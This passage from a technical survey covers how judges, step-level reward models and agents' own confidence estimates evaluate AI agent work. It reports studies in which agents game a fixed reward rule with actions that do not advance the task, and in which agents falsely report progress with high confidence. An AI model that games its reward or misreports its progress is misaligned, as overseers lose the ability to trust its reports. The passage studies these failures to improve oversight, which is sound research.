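| Possible, but leaves the goal out of reach | 0.25 |
| Forces the best remaining plan to return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Makes progress, but is not part of any shortest plan | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest plan | 1 |

In the earlier Blocksworld example, block C sits on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. Removing C from A scores 1. Picking up A scores 0, because C is on top of it. Picking up B is possible, but the hand has to put B down again before it can do anything useful, so that action scores 0.5.

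The calculation needs no annotators or graphics processors. Adding the new labels to existing training sets improved reward models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, with the largest gains outside mathematics. The researchers tested whether each model could find the first error in a solution or recognise that there was none. They combined the accuracies on faulty and correct solutions into an F1 score out of 100.

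| Model and original training data | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | Other subjects (MR-Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PRM800K | 60.6 → 62.9 | 27.6 → 33.5 |
| Llama, PRM800K | 46.9 → 49.3 | 25.9 → 35.7 |
| Qwen, Math-Shepherd | 30.4 → 44.0 | 4.6 → 18.4 |

The strongest existing model of this size had almost the same score in mathematics as before (73.6, up from 73.5). Even after the gains, all these models were poor at finding errors in subjects such as medicine and chemistry.

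The method works only where someone can write down every rule, and the descriptions of the steps come from templates, so they don't read like a model's own reasoning. Pisano and Navigli also excluded problems with very long plans. The order of the scores is also a problem for agents, because an impossible action scores lower than one that puts the goal permanently out of reach. In practice, a rejected tool call usually does no harm, while deleting the only copy of a file can't be undone.

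#### Comparing a trained model with its reference

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, get step scores from models that already exist. Developers usually train a language model by reinforcement learning from an earlier version, the reference model, and limit how far the new version can move away from it. One way is to maximise

E[Σ (r(s, a) − β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)))]

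Here r is the reward, π_ref is the reference model, and the constant β sets the penalty for departing from it. Let Q(s, a) be the return to expect after action a in state s, and let V(s) be the return to expect from s in general, both after subtracting later penalties. The policy that makes the best trade-off is

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β)

so it raises the probability of actions that are better than usual and lowers the rest. Taking logarithms gives

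Q(s, a) − V(s) = β log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))

The left side is the advantage, meaning how much better the action is than what the policy can expect from that state. We can calculate the right side from only two probabilities, the action's probability before and after training. In units of β, a tool call whose probability rose from 0.1 to 0.3 during training scores ln 3, or 1.10, while a reply whose probability fell from 0.4 to 0.2 scores −0.69. Oh and colleagues call this score the progress advantage. In practice they calculate it for each token, a word or part of a word, and combine the results into a score for the step.

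They tested it by generating eight attempts per task on four agent benchmarks and keeping the attempt with the best score. The table shows the average success rate.

| Attempt kept | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| Best of the six other scoring methods | 33.6% | 55.8% |
| Progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| A successful attempt whenever there is one | 45.4% | 67.5% |

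The gain came from online shopping and airline customer service. On the other two benchmarks, the selected attempts did no better than a single attempt in which the model always chose its most likely next token. The score's AUROC for predicting success was 0.72 to 0.87 across four models on airline tasks, but only 0.66 to 0.72 on retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, reached 0.85 to 0.90 on retail tasks for three of the four models.

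The method needs no labels or extra training, but it does need token probabilities from both models, and companies rarely release the exact reference model. Oh and colleagues usually substituted the public base model. To measure how this affects selection, they trained their own model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and used the score to pick one of 128 attempts at each puzzle. The chosen attempt was always successful when they used the true reference, but using the base model beat random selection by only 4.1 percentage points.

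The formula also assumes that training found the best possible policy, which outsiders can't check. The advantage is measured in terms of the developer's reward, so if that reward was higher for confident-sounding answers, the score will be too.

#### Asking a general model

Fan, Zheng and colleagues simply ask. They use Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities, and give it no examples or further training. It reads the task and the log, and for each step it answers whether the step made progress. The credit for a step with probability p is

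c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the eight attempts at that task. The trainer adds w × c to the usual GRPO credit, with w set to 1 or 0.3. Steps now differ from one another even when every attempt fails. In one failed kitchen task, opening the fridge and taking a potato scored high, while commands that did nothing scored near zero.

With this addition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 66.3% to 90.0% on ALFWorld in rooms it had trained in, and from 63.7% to 92.9% in new rooms. In the web shop it rose from 59.1% to 72.2%, but most of the shopping goals tested had also appeared in training. On goals not seen in training, it reached 69.2% without the step scores and 77.0% with them, in single runs. Scoring cost less than $20 for a full ALFWorld run and took under 2% of the training time.

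The researchers ran into a problem when they compared the scores of different kinds of steps. An untrained shopping agent buys the wrong products, so its purchases scored 0.08 on average and its searches 0.46. Training on those differences taught the agent to search more and buy less. In a pilot run, the number of purchases in 128 episodes fell from 39 to 23 within three rounds. The researchers fixed this by comparing purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches.

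They also tried replacing the model with a fixed rule that scored an action 1 if it was valid, new and had an effect, and 0 otherwise. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 rounds, it completed 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO alone.

The evidence for the title's claim that credit assignment "has been addressed" comes from only two simulated environments and one small agent. The scoring model also receives each episode's outcome as input. This hindsight is acceptable in training, where the outcome is known, but the tests do not show how well the model would score steps while a task was still running.

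### How accurately models label steps

*AgentProcessBench* tests general models as step judges, using human labels as the standard. Fan, Chen and colleagues took 200 tasks from four benchmarks: HotpotQA, GAIA, a set of tool-calling tasks called BFCL, and the customer-service simulation τ²-Bench. Five models attempted each task, which gave 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps. Each step has one of three labels:

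- **+1:** the step is correct and clearly advances the task.
- **0:** the step is reasonable but has little or no clear effect, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error.
- **−1:** the step is wrong or harmful. Examples are misreading a tool's output, breaking a policy, or repeating a failed action without a real change.

The instructions for the model judges forbid hindsight, so they should give a reasonable search that finds nothing 0 rather than −1. This brings the labels closer to the third row of the auth.ts table, although a step must still make progress to get +1.

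Under an error-propagation rule, once the agent makes an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. Suppose a customer-service agent misreads an order date and concludes that a refund is allowed. Calculating the refund and issuing it both get −1, even if the arithmetic is right. If the agent then updates the customer's address, that step can get +1.

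Two experts labelled each trajectory and agreed on 89.1% of steps before resolving their disagreements. They could consult labels suggested by three language models, which might have influenced them. A separate group labelled 100 trajectories without these suggestions and agreed with the final labels on 84.1% of steps, so any influence was probably small.

The researchers then tested 20 models as judges. Step accuracy is the share of all steps that the judge labeled correctly. First-error accuracy is the share of trajectories in which the judge found the first −1 step, or correctly reported that there was none.

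| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

A judge that labelled every step +1 would be right roughly 60% of the time, and the weaker models did no better by this measure. The best judge did much better but still missed the first error, or flagged one that didn't exist, in about a third of trajectories. Finding the first error matters most for repair, because an agent that goes back to a later step keeps the original mistake. On the longest quarter of trajectories, first-error accuracy fell by a further 11 to 22 percentage points. These figures do not cover the stronger models that have appeared since.

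#### Positive bias and neutral steps

Fan, Chen and colleagues examined two judges in detail, a Gemini model and a Qwen model. Both gave +1 too often, to wrong steps and to neutral ones, which is false acceptance at the level of a single step. The bias was stronger in the Qwen model. The judges overlooked small factual errors in long messages, for example, and did not notice when an agent kept repeating a failed action.

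Neutral steps were the hardest to label. A search's usefulness may depend on what the agent does with the results several steps later. The judge also has to distinguish reasonable exploration from pointless repetition. Some judges marked correct steps as wrong because they applied a rule that was not in the task.

A high share of correct steps does not mean that an agent succeeds often. Qwen3 4B had the lowest success rate of the five agents but a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks, before it could accumulate more errors.

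#### Choosing among eight attempts

Fan, Chen and colleagues tested whether step labels are useful in practice by having judges choose one of eight attempts at each task in a set from GAIA. The judges could choose by their verdict on the final result or by the number or share of +1 steps. In a two-stage version, they first kept the attempts they considered successful, then used the step labels to choose among them.

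| Judge | Final verdict | Two stages | Most +1 steps | Highest share of +1 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 56.6% | 64.2% | 50.9% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 56.6% | 58.5% | 49.1% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 35.9% | 50.9% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 37.7% | 43.4% | 41.5% | 47.2% |

A majority vote over the eight answers was right 49.1% of the time. Picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 77.4%, which is 13 percentage points higher than the best judge scored.

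Adding step labels to the final verdict helped every judge, but the test apparently had only 53 tasks, since all the percentages are multiples of 1/53. The best judge's improvement from 56.6% to 64.2% is therefore a difference of four tasks. The same judge fell to 50.9% when it labelled each step independently instead of following the error-propagation rule. Gemini also did worse without the rule, but DeepSeek without reasoning did slightly better. The rule probably helps only if the judge can identify the original error, because otherwise the rule spreads a wrong label over many steps.

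### Silent errors and useful failures

In data analysis, judges that only read the record of an agent's work can miss silent errors, where nothing in the output signals a problem. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to draw a map with a 5.5 km risk zone around proposed roads. The program ran, saved an image and reported success, but the zone was missing from the map. An existing reward model marked the step as correct.

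In another case, an agent guessed a column name in a data file and got an error message. The error gave it information it needed to correct itself. Existing reward models often gave such steps very low scores, even in attempts that ended with the right answer. A search guided by those scores may discard an attempt just as the agent is learning how its data is organised.

Qiu and colleagues built DataPRM, a judge that addresses both problems. It can run its own code on the data, query images and consult documents before it scores a step. It gives a correct step 1, a recoverable error 0.5 and an unrecoverable error 0. The researchers trained this 4-billion-parameter model on more than 7,000 examples labelled mainly by another language model. On 100 examples that people checked, 86% of the labels were right.

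The table shows accuracy on DABStep, a set of data-analysis questions, when each method selected one of several attempts by the same agent.

| Selection method | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.7% | 37.1% | 38.0% |
| The agent's own model as judge | 35.6% | 37.6% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 30.2% | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 29.1% | 26.7% | 23.6% |
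| DataPRM | 37.1% | 39.8% | 40.9% |

ReasonFlux became steadily less accurate as it had more attempts to choose from, because a larger pool also contains more wrong attempts whose errors it fails to detect.

DataPRM has a modest lead of 2.9 percentage points over a majority vote with 16 attempts. A version that only read the record scored 38.9%. Access to the data raised this to 39.8%, and the middle score for recoverable errors added another point. On a second benchmark of 78 tasks, also with 16 attempts at each, DataPRM solved two more tasks than the majority vote. It used about three times as many tokens as GenPRM, a larger judge that does not run code on the data.

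### Combining step scores

To choose between whole attempts, a program has to turn their step scores into one number. It can add them, average them or take the lowest, and the choice can decide which attempt wins. Take three attempts at one task:

| Attempt | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.40 | 0.80 | **0.80** |
| B | 0.95 five times, then 0.3 | 5.05 | **0.84** | 0.30 |
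| C | 0.6 ten times | **6.00** | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Adding the scores selects C because it has the most steps, even though all of them are mediocre. Averaging removes the effect of length but selects B, whose five strong steps outweigh one that is probably wrong. Taking the minimum selects A. This method suits tasks in which one bad action, such as a payment to the wrong account, can't be reversed. But a single unfairly low score can then eliminate an excellent attempt, and judges that penalise exploration give many such scores.

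The right calculation depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability of success given everything so far, the latest one already takes account of the earlier steps, and adding them all counts the same evidence repeatedly. If each score is instead the change in that probability, the sum is meaningful, because it equals the total change from start to finish. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a weighted sum of the probabilities,

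R = Σ γᴷ⁻ᵏ rₖ

where K is the number of steps. With γ below 1, later steps count more. In a ten-step attempt with γ at 0.9, the first score has only 39% of the weight of the last.

On GAIA, choosing the attempt with the highest share of +1 steps worked better for all five judges than choosing the one with the most +1 steps. Failed GAIA attempts in *AgentProcessBench* averaged 7.8 steps and successful ones 4.0, so counting +1 steps favors longer attempts, which are more likely to have failed.

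Oh and colleagues found that the best way to combine token scores also depended on the purpose. Averaging the token scores within each step and then taking the lowest step score worked well for choosing among eight attempts. Taking the highest token score within each step and then averaging over the steps worked best for predicting whether an attempt had succeeded. Their main results use the best combination for each task, which makes the method look somewhat better than it would on a new task, where the best combination isn't known in advance. The method still beat the ones they compared it with when they used one fixed combination throughout.

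## Estimating the chance of success before, during and after a task

Step scores can help a program choose between attempts. But a person deciding whether to give an agent a task, let it continue or accept its work needs to know how likely the whole task is to succeed. Researchers usually ask the model to estimate this probability as a number between 0 and 100.

Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changes to an average of about 107 lines in four files. Separate copies of each model estimated the chance of success at three stages.

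| Stage | What the copy can inspect | What the prompt asks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | The issue and the original code | How likely is an agent to solve this? |
| During the work | The record of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps | Is the approach sound, and how likely is success? |
| After the work | The issue and the code with the patch applied | How likely is the patch to be correct? |

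The copies could search the files but could not see test results. A working agent can usually run some tests, so its estimates might be better than theirs.

### Agentic overconfidence

Before and after the work, all three models predicted far more success than they achieved. Kaddour and colleagues call this agentic overconfidence.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after, when told to find bugs |
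|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Guessing 35% for every GPT patch would have been more accurate than GPT's own estimates after the work. The fixed guess gives a Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.23, while GPT's estimates scored 0.40 (lower is better). Consulting all three models didn't help much either. On 87% of tasks, the models agreed beforehand on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

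The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures. The table shows AUROC, with 95% intervals in brackets where the paper gives them.

| Model | Before | After | After, when told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

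All but one of these intervals include 0.5, the value for random guessing. Each model did slightly better before seeing the patch than after, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. One case suggests how a patch could mislead a model. For a task on the web browser qutebrowser, GPT estimated a 45% chance of success before seeing the patch, because an agent might not know the exact name of a Chromium setting. After reading a plausible patch that in fact failed, it estimated 82%.

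The estimates fell during the work. Between the 25% and 75% points of a run, Claude's average dropped from 58% to 17%, GPT's from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. But the estimates fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, and Claude's fell slightly more in successful runs (46 percentage points against 38). Stopping runs when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped successful runs as well as failed ones.

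In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic work on 499 SWE-bench Verified tasks and estimate their chance of success after every tool call. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. The Claude Sonnet models' confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail, so their AUROC improved early, but it later fell below its starting value. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after finishing than after the first step. Models trained to reason did no better than the others.

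The two experiments used different models, tasks and prompts, so they can't show why confidence fell in one and rose in the other. In both, most models' estimates did not become clearly more informative as the work progressed.

### Telling the model to find bugs

The last column in each of the two tables above comes from a prompt that tells the copy to look for problems in a patch and then estimate its chance of success, instead of asking the copy to confirm that the patch is correct. In one task, a patch for the Open Library website added a missing field to the list of data that the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that another function would leave the field out of the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. A bug-finding review cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary one.

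The new prompt lowered every model's average estimate, which improves calibration when most patches fail. Lower estimates improve discrimination only if they fall further for patches that failed than for patches that worked. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 points for patches that failed, so the prompt only made GPT more pessimistic. The corresponding drops were 5 and 18 points for Gemini, and 8 and 16 for Claude. Those two models may have become better at spotting bad patches, but with so few successes the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

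Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether models favour their own patches, using a sample of 25. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Gemini also preferred GPT's patches, giving them 91% and its own 72%. GPT had solved more of the 100 tasks, so its apparent bias may partly reflect better work. Both models overrated both sets of patches, so favouring their own work can't be the only cause of their overconfidence.

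### Forecasts by newer models

Later models are still often overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on two sets of command-line tasks from the task description alone. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41.

Models can err in either direction. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read recent research papers and designed 415 small experiments. For each experiment, the model set a threshold and estimated the chance that the result would pass it. On average, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol overestimated this chance, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 underestimated it. Overall, the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a prediction based on how often the other experiments had passed.

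A model that had designed an experiment was not measurably better at predicting the result than a fresh copy that had read only the paper and the experiment descriptions. Both were predicting what the experiment would find when another model ran it, not whether an agent could complete a task.

### Tracking progress in a simulated home

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) compared agents' judgments with the true state of a simulated home after every action. Eight current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each attempted 100 household tasks. The agent saw an image from its own viewpoint and a list of visible objects. In about half of the 800 runs, the simulator interfered at least once without announcing it, for example by stopping the agent halfway across a room or making it drop something.

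Before starting, the agent predicted which of the user's requirements it would meet. During the task, it repeatedly reported which requirements it had met so far and which it expected to meet by the end. It also reported each time whether its last action had led to progress, no change or a setback. Afterwards, it reported which requirements it had met. The agent gave a confidence level with each report.

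Late in a task, all eight models overestimated how much they had completed, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. They often reported progress when they had made none. One agent that had to eat some bread picked up and ate an aubergine instead, then reported progress with 96% confidence. The agents also often failed to detect when they had lost earlier progress. A DeepSeek agent correctly reported progress after picking up a mop, but when the simulator made it drop the mop, it reported no change with 99% confidence.

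#### The dropped bread

One task was to find and eat some bread, then lie down. The simulator made the agent drop the bread. The next image showed the bread on the floor, and the agent's hunger level was unchanged. But the agent inferred from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread, and reported progress with 88% confidence. It had lost progress, because it no longer held the bread.

If the agent keeps this belief, its later reports will also be wrong. It will count eating as complete and think it only has to lie down, so meeting both requirements will seem more likely than before. Unless it notices the bread and tries again, it will repeat the mistake in its final review.

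Across all runs, when agents kept the same forecast after a false progress report, their confidence in it rose on average. When they changed the forecast, predicted completion rose by an average of 30.6 percentage points and forecast accuracy fell by 27.3.

#### Better forecasts and useful rankings

Despite such errors, forecasts of the final outcome generally improved during a task. All eight models were more accurate in their final review than in their first forecast, though they still tended to overestimate what they had achieved. Forecasting becomes easier as fewer actions remain, but judging current progress becomes harder. At first, "nothing is finished" is usually right, while later the agent must check whether each requirement is met and whether earlier results still hold.

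The agents changed their forecast in only 12.5% of consecutive reports. Those changes raised accuracy by 36.4 to 58.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Of the forecasts they left unchanged, 90.9% predicted complete success.

Confidence was usually too high, but it still helped distinguish right judgments from wrong ones, with AUROC ranging from 0.53 to 0.93 across all types of report. Most models could also rank their reports within a single run. When judging current progress, GPT-6.1 Terra had an average within-run AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.56 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

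### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

If a model's stated probabilities are too high in a consistent way, a program can use past results to correct them. This is called recalibration. Yang and colleagues use the formula

q̃ = σ(a × logit(q) + b), with a ≥ 0

where q is the stated confidence and q̃ is the corrected one. The function logit(q) = ln(q / (1 − q)) turns a probability into a number that can take any value, and σ turns the result back into a probability. The program chooses a and b so that the corrected probabilities match results on tasks with known outcomes. Changing b moves all the probabilities up or down, while a spreads them out or squeezes them together.

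If a is 1 and b is −1.8, a stated 90% becomes 60% and a stated 70% becomes 28%. The judgments stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. If the agent gave 90% to one good patch and one bad patch, both now get 60%, and the user still can't tell which is bad. If a is 0, every judgment gets the same probability, so the score loses any discrimination it had.

Yang and colleagues tested the correction on tasks they had not used to fit it. The table shows results for reports on whether the last action had changed anything.

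| Model | AUROC before correction | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.83 | 0.056 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.75 | 0.279 | 0.070 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.64 | 0.111 | 0.038 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.53 | 0.204 | 0.0003 |

After correction, Gemini had almost perfect calibration despite the worst discrimination. All its probabilities fell into one bin, close to its average accuracy, so they were about as useful for finding errors as giving every bug fix a 0.6 chance of success.

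Recalibration also corrected GPT's patch estimates better than the bug-finding prompt did. Kaddour and colleagues reduced the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01 by recalibrating them, while the prompt only reduced it to 0.30. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) found that recalibration had the same limit in four small open coding models. It brought their probabilities much closer to actual pass rates, but the recalibrated probabilities predicted individual results little better than each benchmark's average pass rate did.

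A correction fitted to one kind of task may also be wrong for another. In *Blind Spots*, models lowered their predictions on the harder of the two task sets, but their success rates fell by more. A correction based on the easier set would therefore have left them slightly overconfident on the harder one.

Improving discrimination requires information that the agent's stated confidence doesn't contain. Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, get it from the text the agent has already written. They use a small model trained on similar agents' output to measure how unexpected each token is. A simple statistical model then takes these measurements, separately for reasoning and commands, and predicts whether the next piece of code will run without an error. On SWE-bench Verified, its predictions reached an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the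 agent's stated confidence. The method doesn't predict whether the code fixes the bug.

### Hard tasks or bad attempts

Developers can also train an agent to state better probabilities. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had agents write a confidence level, c, with every action. The result of the whole attempt, Y, is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the confidence earns the reward

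1 − (c − Y)²

If the true chance of success is p and the agent reports c, its expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². The agent can change only the last term, so its expected reward is highest when it reports c = p.

Hathidara trained four versions of a Qwen2.5-7B agent on ALFWorld, each with a small addition to this reward to discourage extreme or uniform answers. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of the improvement came from the agents learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Always answering 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

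Discrimination also improved, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The early steps are a fairer test because failed attempts last longer. Over whole attempts, a rule that just lowered its score with every step did at least as well as the trained agents.

The gain came mainly from recognising hard tasks. When Hathidara compared only attempts at the same task, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no clear improvement. In TextWorld, another set of text games, training raised this AUROC by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt. An agent with this ability could help identify tasks to give to a person, but it would be much less useful for choosing the best of several attempts at one task.

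### Scoring every step or the whole answer

Estimates can also differ according to how much work the judge scores at once. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, compared two ways of scoring a series of responses R₁ to Rₙ to the queries Q₁ to Qₙ:

- **Whole answer:** score = S(R₁, …, Rₙ | Q₁, …, Qₙ)
- **Every step:** score = the lowest value of S(Rᵢ | Q₁, …, Qᵢ, R₁, …, Rᵢ₋₁)

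In both cases, S is the judge's confidence that the responses it scores are right. The agent, a small Llama model, solved school mathematics problems with a calculator and answered series of questions about a text. The table shows how well several scores identified work that contained an error, measured by AUROC.

| Source of the score | Mathematics, whole | Mathematics, steps | Conversation, whole | Conversation, steps |
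|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| Scorer trained on labelled answers | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |
| Agent's token probabilities | 0.649 | 0.395 | 0.523 | 0.849 |

Scoring every step worked better for conversations, which averaged 13.5 questions. The agent answered 81% of questions correctly but got every answer right in only 16% of conversations. A judge that gives one score to the whole conversation may easily miss a single wrong answer.

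In mathematics, GPT-4.1-mini did much better when it read the whole solution. If an answer is accepted or rejected on its lowest step score, a judge that wrongly gives a low score to 5% of correct steps, with independent mistakes, will reject 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%, of entirely correct 13-step answers.

Scoring each step can also catch right answers reached through bad reasoning. In 60 of 879 mathematics problems, the agent got the right answer despite a wrong step. In one, it made up two people's ages and was still right because the question depended only on their sum. The trained scorer caught 60% of these cases when it scored each step and 37% when it scored the whole solution. GPT-4.1-mini again did better with the whole solution, catching 50%, compared with 30% when it scored each step. Whether to score steps or whole solutions therefore depends on the judge as well as the task.

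### Learning from the consequences of past actions

A model might get better at predicting its own success if it could see how its earlier predictions turned out. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models nine coding jobs in a row. A model earned $1 for each accepted job it completed and lost $1 for each one it failed, and it could see the results of all the jobs it had accepted. The researchers chose jobs so that each model could do about half of them. Every model still predicted a success rate above 50% on the ninth job. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to turn down more jobs and earned more money, but became only slightly better at telling which jobs they could do.

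Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic Experience Bank*, give the judge a more detailed record of past actions and its own mistakes:

1. Before each action, a language model acting as critic estimates the chance that the action will advance the task.
2. When the attempt ends, the same model reads the whole record and labels each step productive or unproductive. It does this five times, and the majority label wins.
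3. The program stores the task, the situation, the action, what happened, the label and the critic's original estimate.
4. Before a later action, the program finds the two most similar productive records and the two most similar unproductive ones. The critic reads these before making its new estimate.

The bank of records starts empty and grows after every attempt, while the model's weights stay the same. The critic uses these records to judge the agent's actions, whereas a Reflexion agent uses its notes to choose better ones.

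Suppose the agent working on auth.ts proposes a command to install a missing package. The command looks right, and the critic might give it a 90% chance of success. But the bank contains two similar commands that also got 90% and failed because the computer had no internet access. Those failures are evidence against the new command that the critic could not get from the command itself.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on websites, phone apps and command-line tasks, with three models. Its calibration, Brier score and AUROC matched or beat those of six other methods for every combination of task type and model. On Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks, they also tested GPT-5.4 as the critic with and without parts of the method.

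| Version | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.176 | 0.704 |
| Randomly chosen records | 0.218 | 0.682 |
| Only productive records | 0.241 | 0.671 |
| No records | 0.318 | 0.672 |

The records improved calibration much more than discrimination. Without examples of failure, AUROC was no higher than with no records at all. Even with the full method, the critic's probabilities were not very accurate. Its Brier score was 0.206, worse than the 0.156 it would have got by always answering 19.4%, the share of proposed actions that were correct under the benchmark's rules. However, a constant answer couldn't rank actions, and a developer would need labelled data to know the right percentage.

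The small gain in ranking also had limited practical value. Zeng and colleagues simulated a perfect reviewer who corrected the three lowest-scored steps in each Mind2Web task, which raised the share of fully correct tasks from 2.1% to 23.7%. The share was 22.8% when the steps were chosen by the agent's ordinary stated confidence, and would have been 34.9% if the reviewer had been given the steps that were actually wrong.

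The method relies on a model to label past steps. On Mind2Web, replacing those labels with the benchmark's own lowered expected calibration error (ECE) only slightly, from 0.176 to 0.169. On AMEX, a set of phone tasks, the model's labels produced 61% of the improvement that the benchmark's labels did.

The benchmark's labels are also flawed because they count any action that differs from the recorded human one as wrong. When GPT-5.4 judged the Mind2Web steps more leniently, it accepted 32% of them, and the critic's AUROC rose to 0.835. But GPT-5.4 had also served as the critic and labelled the records in the bank, so some of the increase may come from consistency between its own judgments.

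## Why models misjudge their own work

Suppose the agent repairing auth.ts writes code that treats a login's expiry time as seconds, but the library returns milliseconds. The agent reviews its edit and approves it. It could miss the error for several reasons. It may not know which unit the library uses. The code may look right because it resembles code the model usually writes. The model may judge the edit more leniently because it appears in the model's own messages. Or its earlier messages may already contain calculations in seconds, and it continues the pattern.

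These causes look alike in a single failure. To tell them apart, researchers compare many cases that differ in one respect.

| Possible cause | What the experiment varies |
|---|---|
| Solver and checker lack the same knowledge | Which models attempt or check the same item |
| Preference for familiar text | Which judge rates the same answer |
| Having just produced the output | Where the same output appears in the conversation |
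| Earlier errors in the context | How many errors the history contains |

### When checkers make the same mistakes

Extra checks help only if they fail on different cases. If three independent checks each accept a wrong result 60% of the time, all three accept it 0.6³, or 21.6%, of the time. If the checks always fail together, the rate stays at 60% no matter how many checks a developer adds.

The voting rule also matters. The table shows how often three checks together accept a wrong result.

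| Each check accepts | All three must accept | Two of three must accept | Checks always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21.6% | 64.8% | 60% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 10.4% | 20% |

With the 60% checks, a majority vote does slightly worse than a single check. Under Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, but only if each voter is right more often than not and votes independently. Requiring all three checks to accept avoids this problem but rejects some correct results. If each check independently accepts 95% of correct results, all three accept only 86%.

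Language models often meet Condorcet's first condition, but their errors are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 people served as the standard. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

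n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges, and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, n_eff is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise n_eff above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

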